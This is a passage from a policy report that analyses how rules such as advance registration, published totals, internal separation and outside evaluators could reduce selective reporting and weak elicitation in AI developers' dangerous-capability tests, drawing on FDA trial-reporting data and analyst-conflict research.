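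Compliance with the duty to post results is also poor. FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably had to report them. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the 29.6% figure does not prove this, because it does not show what the missing results were and because some of the late sponsors were publicly funded and had no drug to sell.

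Weak enforcement is one likely reason. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. By mid-2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no penalties. The agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

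Results that do appear are often late or incomplete. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that sponsors took longer, on average, than the one-year limit to post results. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of completed trials with posted results gave either an estimate of the treatment's effect or a measure of statistical significance for the main outcome.

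Sponsors also fall behind on studies that the FDA orders as a condition of approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found many of these studies behind schedule or overdue. But RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research in which companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results. These findings are consistent if companies usually finish late, but late results do little for patients who have already taken the drug.

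Registration has reduced selective reporting without ending it, and has made the remaining problem measurable. Without a list of trials, the FDA could not have calculated that 29.6% of results were missing. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for danger tests.

### Proposals to register AI tests

Several proposals would have AI developers register something in advance, though often not their tests for dangerous capabilities. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep a database of the most advanced models, and that developers register each model before releasing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government before large training runs, and might later require a risk assessment that includes their testing plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would make high-risk organisations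 register research plans with a verification authority, mainly to keep them from doing forbidden research by accident. These proposals have other aims, but officials with a test plan on file could notice if a result was missing.

Two reporting standards come closer to the practice in drug trials. In one, Reuel and colleagues ask whether the people building an evaluation first published a time-stamped plan covering what it would measure, what access to the model it would need and how they would choose or exclude tasks. The other, STREAM, covers whether a developer committed beforehand to which results would change its conclusion. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues invented, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average human expert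 on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A developer that had filed such a list could still decide afterwards that beating the experts did not matter, but it would have to do so openly.

*Reproducibility* (2025) argues for compulsory registration in AI research generally. It notes that no AI journal or conference currently requires this, and that researchers who have tried registration in other fields recommend it despite longer projects and more stress. Some AI researchers already register voluntarily. For example, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, publicly registered its plan and listed its departures from that plan. However, the audit studied published papers, so its researchers did not face the time pressure of testing a product three weeks before launch.

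Registration would be easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes months or years and involves hospitals and patients, so a company can hardly run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer can run an automated test in a few days, look at the score and then decide whether to register the test. To prevent this, a rule could require registration before the model finishes training, or an outside body could keep the questions secret until the official test. The registered plan would also have to state which version of the model will take each test. Otherwise a developer with many versions could report whichever scored lowest.

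### Twelve planned tests under six rules

Suppose a developer plans 12 dangerous capability evaluations and runs 10. Three results are alarming and seven are reassuring. If the developer publishes all seven reassuring results but only one alarming one, readers see one alarming result in eight (12.5%), when the true share is three in ten (30%).

With a conflict statement, the developer warns readers that it profits from the model, but they still see a figure of one in eight. A reader who doubles it to be safe gets 25%, and one who triples it gets 38%. Neither has any basis for choosing a multiplier, because a developer that had published everything would print the same warning.

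A rule requiring published totals works better. American brokers must publish the percentages of their ratings that are buys, holds and sells. Under a similar rule, this developer would report that it ran ten tests and that three were alarming. Readers would learn the true share and could work out that two alarming results were missing, though not whether they concerned biology or hacking. But anyone who followed a broker's ratings could check its totals, and nobody outside the developer can count tests it never published. The developer also decides which results count as alarming, so it could reduce the total to two in ten by relabelling one "inconclusive".

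If the developer must publish every test it ran, readers see all ten results and can dispute the labels. They still do not know about the two tests it planned and dropped. Suppose it dropped them because pilot runs looked bad. Had it finished both, five of the 12 results (42%) would have been alarming, but readers see only three alarming results in ten (30%).

With advance registration, readers know about all 12 planned tests. If the rule stops there, they see eight results, one of them alarming, and four gaps. The alarming share of the 12 could be anywhere from 8% (one test), if the gaps hide nothing alarming, to 42% (five tests), if they all do. If readers assume the worst, the developer has a reason to fill the gaps. If the developer must also report every result and explain every test it dropped, readers see ten results, three of them alarming, and two explanations. The range for all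 12 then narrows to between 25% and 42%. This assumes that developers comply. If they left out results as often as sponsors of American drug trials do, three or four of the 12 would still be missing.

If internal separation lets testers publish without a manager's approval and keeps their pay independent of the launch, they will probably release the two missing results, and readers will see 30%. But outsiders could not tell an honest report from a censored one, because the rule does not require a list of tests. At the banks in the Global Settlement, separation and enforcement together cut affiliated analysts' bias by as much as 81%. Closing 81% of the gap in this example would raise the visible share from 12.5% to about 27%. That is probably too optimistic for AI, because the testers would still work for the company whose product they were judging.

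Outside evaluators with a right to publish could report the full three in ten and run the two dropped tests themselves, but only if they can read the developer's plans and test records. Evaluators who can only send prompts to the model could add their own results but would not learn what the developer had left out. Even with good access, a developer determined to hide two results from its auditors might well succeed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

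The terms of publication also affect when readers learn of the missing alarming results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators could freely publish independent tests of a model OpenAI had released, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish work from before the release. An evaluator who found those results early might therefore have to wait for the launch and repeat the tests before warning the public.

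### When two of the reassuring results are wrong

Now suppose that two of the seven reassuring results came from weak elicitation. The testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, and with proper effort both results would have been alarming. The true share of alarming results would then be five in ten. Even if the developer honestly published all ten results, or accurate totals, readers would still see a share of 30%.

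Weak effort to elicit dangerous capabilities makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence of safety, and Kaur's method shows how much weaker. If a test exposes 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a safe model is nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If weak elicitation means the test exposes only 20% of dangerous models, and it still flags 10% of safe ones, a safe model is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of safety.

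A publication rule that covered methods as well as scores could help expert readers notice the problem. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that scores 47% in the standard test, 53% with better scaffolding, and 64% when the testers also give it more resources and keep the best of five answers. A reader who sees all three figures can tell that more effort might raise the score further. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers who keep their scaffolding secret could also run the same model with the best public scaffolding and show that their own does at least as well.

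Registration would expose weak elicitation only if the plan specified how much effort would go into it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that developers disclose who will test a model, what resources those testers will have and how many weeks they will get. If a plan specified six weeks and the testers got one, the difference would be visible. The plan should also include the prompts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that small changes to prompts can substantially alter the results. But a developer could register a weak plan and follow it exactly.

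Internal separation would reduce testers' motive to make a weak effort, since they would no longer gain from a low score. It would not help if they lacked time or skill, and readers would see no sign of this shortage.

Repeating the tests is the most direct check. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that independent evaluations can give a fuller picture of a model's abilities than the developer's own. Evaluators need not repeat every test. If they choose two of the seven reassuring tests at random, they have a 52% chance of including at least one of the two bad ones, rising to 71% with three tests and 86% with four. Reading the developer's logs first would improve these odds, because evaluators could pick the tests that received the least effort. All of this assumes that the evaluators are better than the developer's testers at drawing out the model's ability, or at least have more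 time.

### Which rules address which kind of skew

The table matches the six rules to the five places where skew can enter. "E" marks an entry that rests at least partly on evidence, and "R" marks one that rests on reasoning alone. Only nine of the 30 entries are marked "E", and only one of those, on outside evaluators' effort, draws on tests of AI models. Its evidence from those tests is a few cases in which outsiders got higher scores than the developer. The rest of the evidence comes from stock research, drug trials and the coin experiment. The drug trial evidence for full publication overlaps with the evidence for advance registration, because the United States introduced both within a few years of each other and researchers cannot fully separate their effects.

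| Rule | Choice of tests | Effort | Selection of results | Interpretation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict statement | No help (R) | No help (R) | No help (R) | Little help, and can make advice worse (E) | No help (R) |
| Published totals | No help (R) | No help (R) | Helps if someone can check the count (R) | Some help in judging how far to discount (E) | No help (R) |
| Full publication of tests run | No help, and may discourage testing (R) | Helps experts if it covers methods (R) | Helps if enforced (E) | Lets readers draw their own conclusions (R) | Helps only with an enforced deadline (E) |
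| Advance registration | Reveals dropped tests (R) | Helps if the plan specifies the effort (R) | Reduces it without ending it (E) | Helps if the plan sets the pass marks (E) | Reveals delays if the plan sets dates (R) |
| Internal separation | Some help (R) | Reduces the motive for weak tests (R) | Some help, but outsiders cannot check (R) | Helps with strong enforcement, probably less than on Wall Street (E) | Some help (R) |
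| Outside evaluators with a right to publish | Helps if they can add tests (R) | Helps if they can repeat tests (E) | Helps if they can read the records (R) | Adds a second opinion with less reason to flatter (E) | Helps if they may publish before launch (R) |
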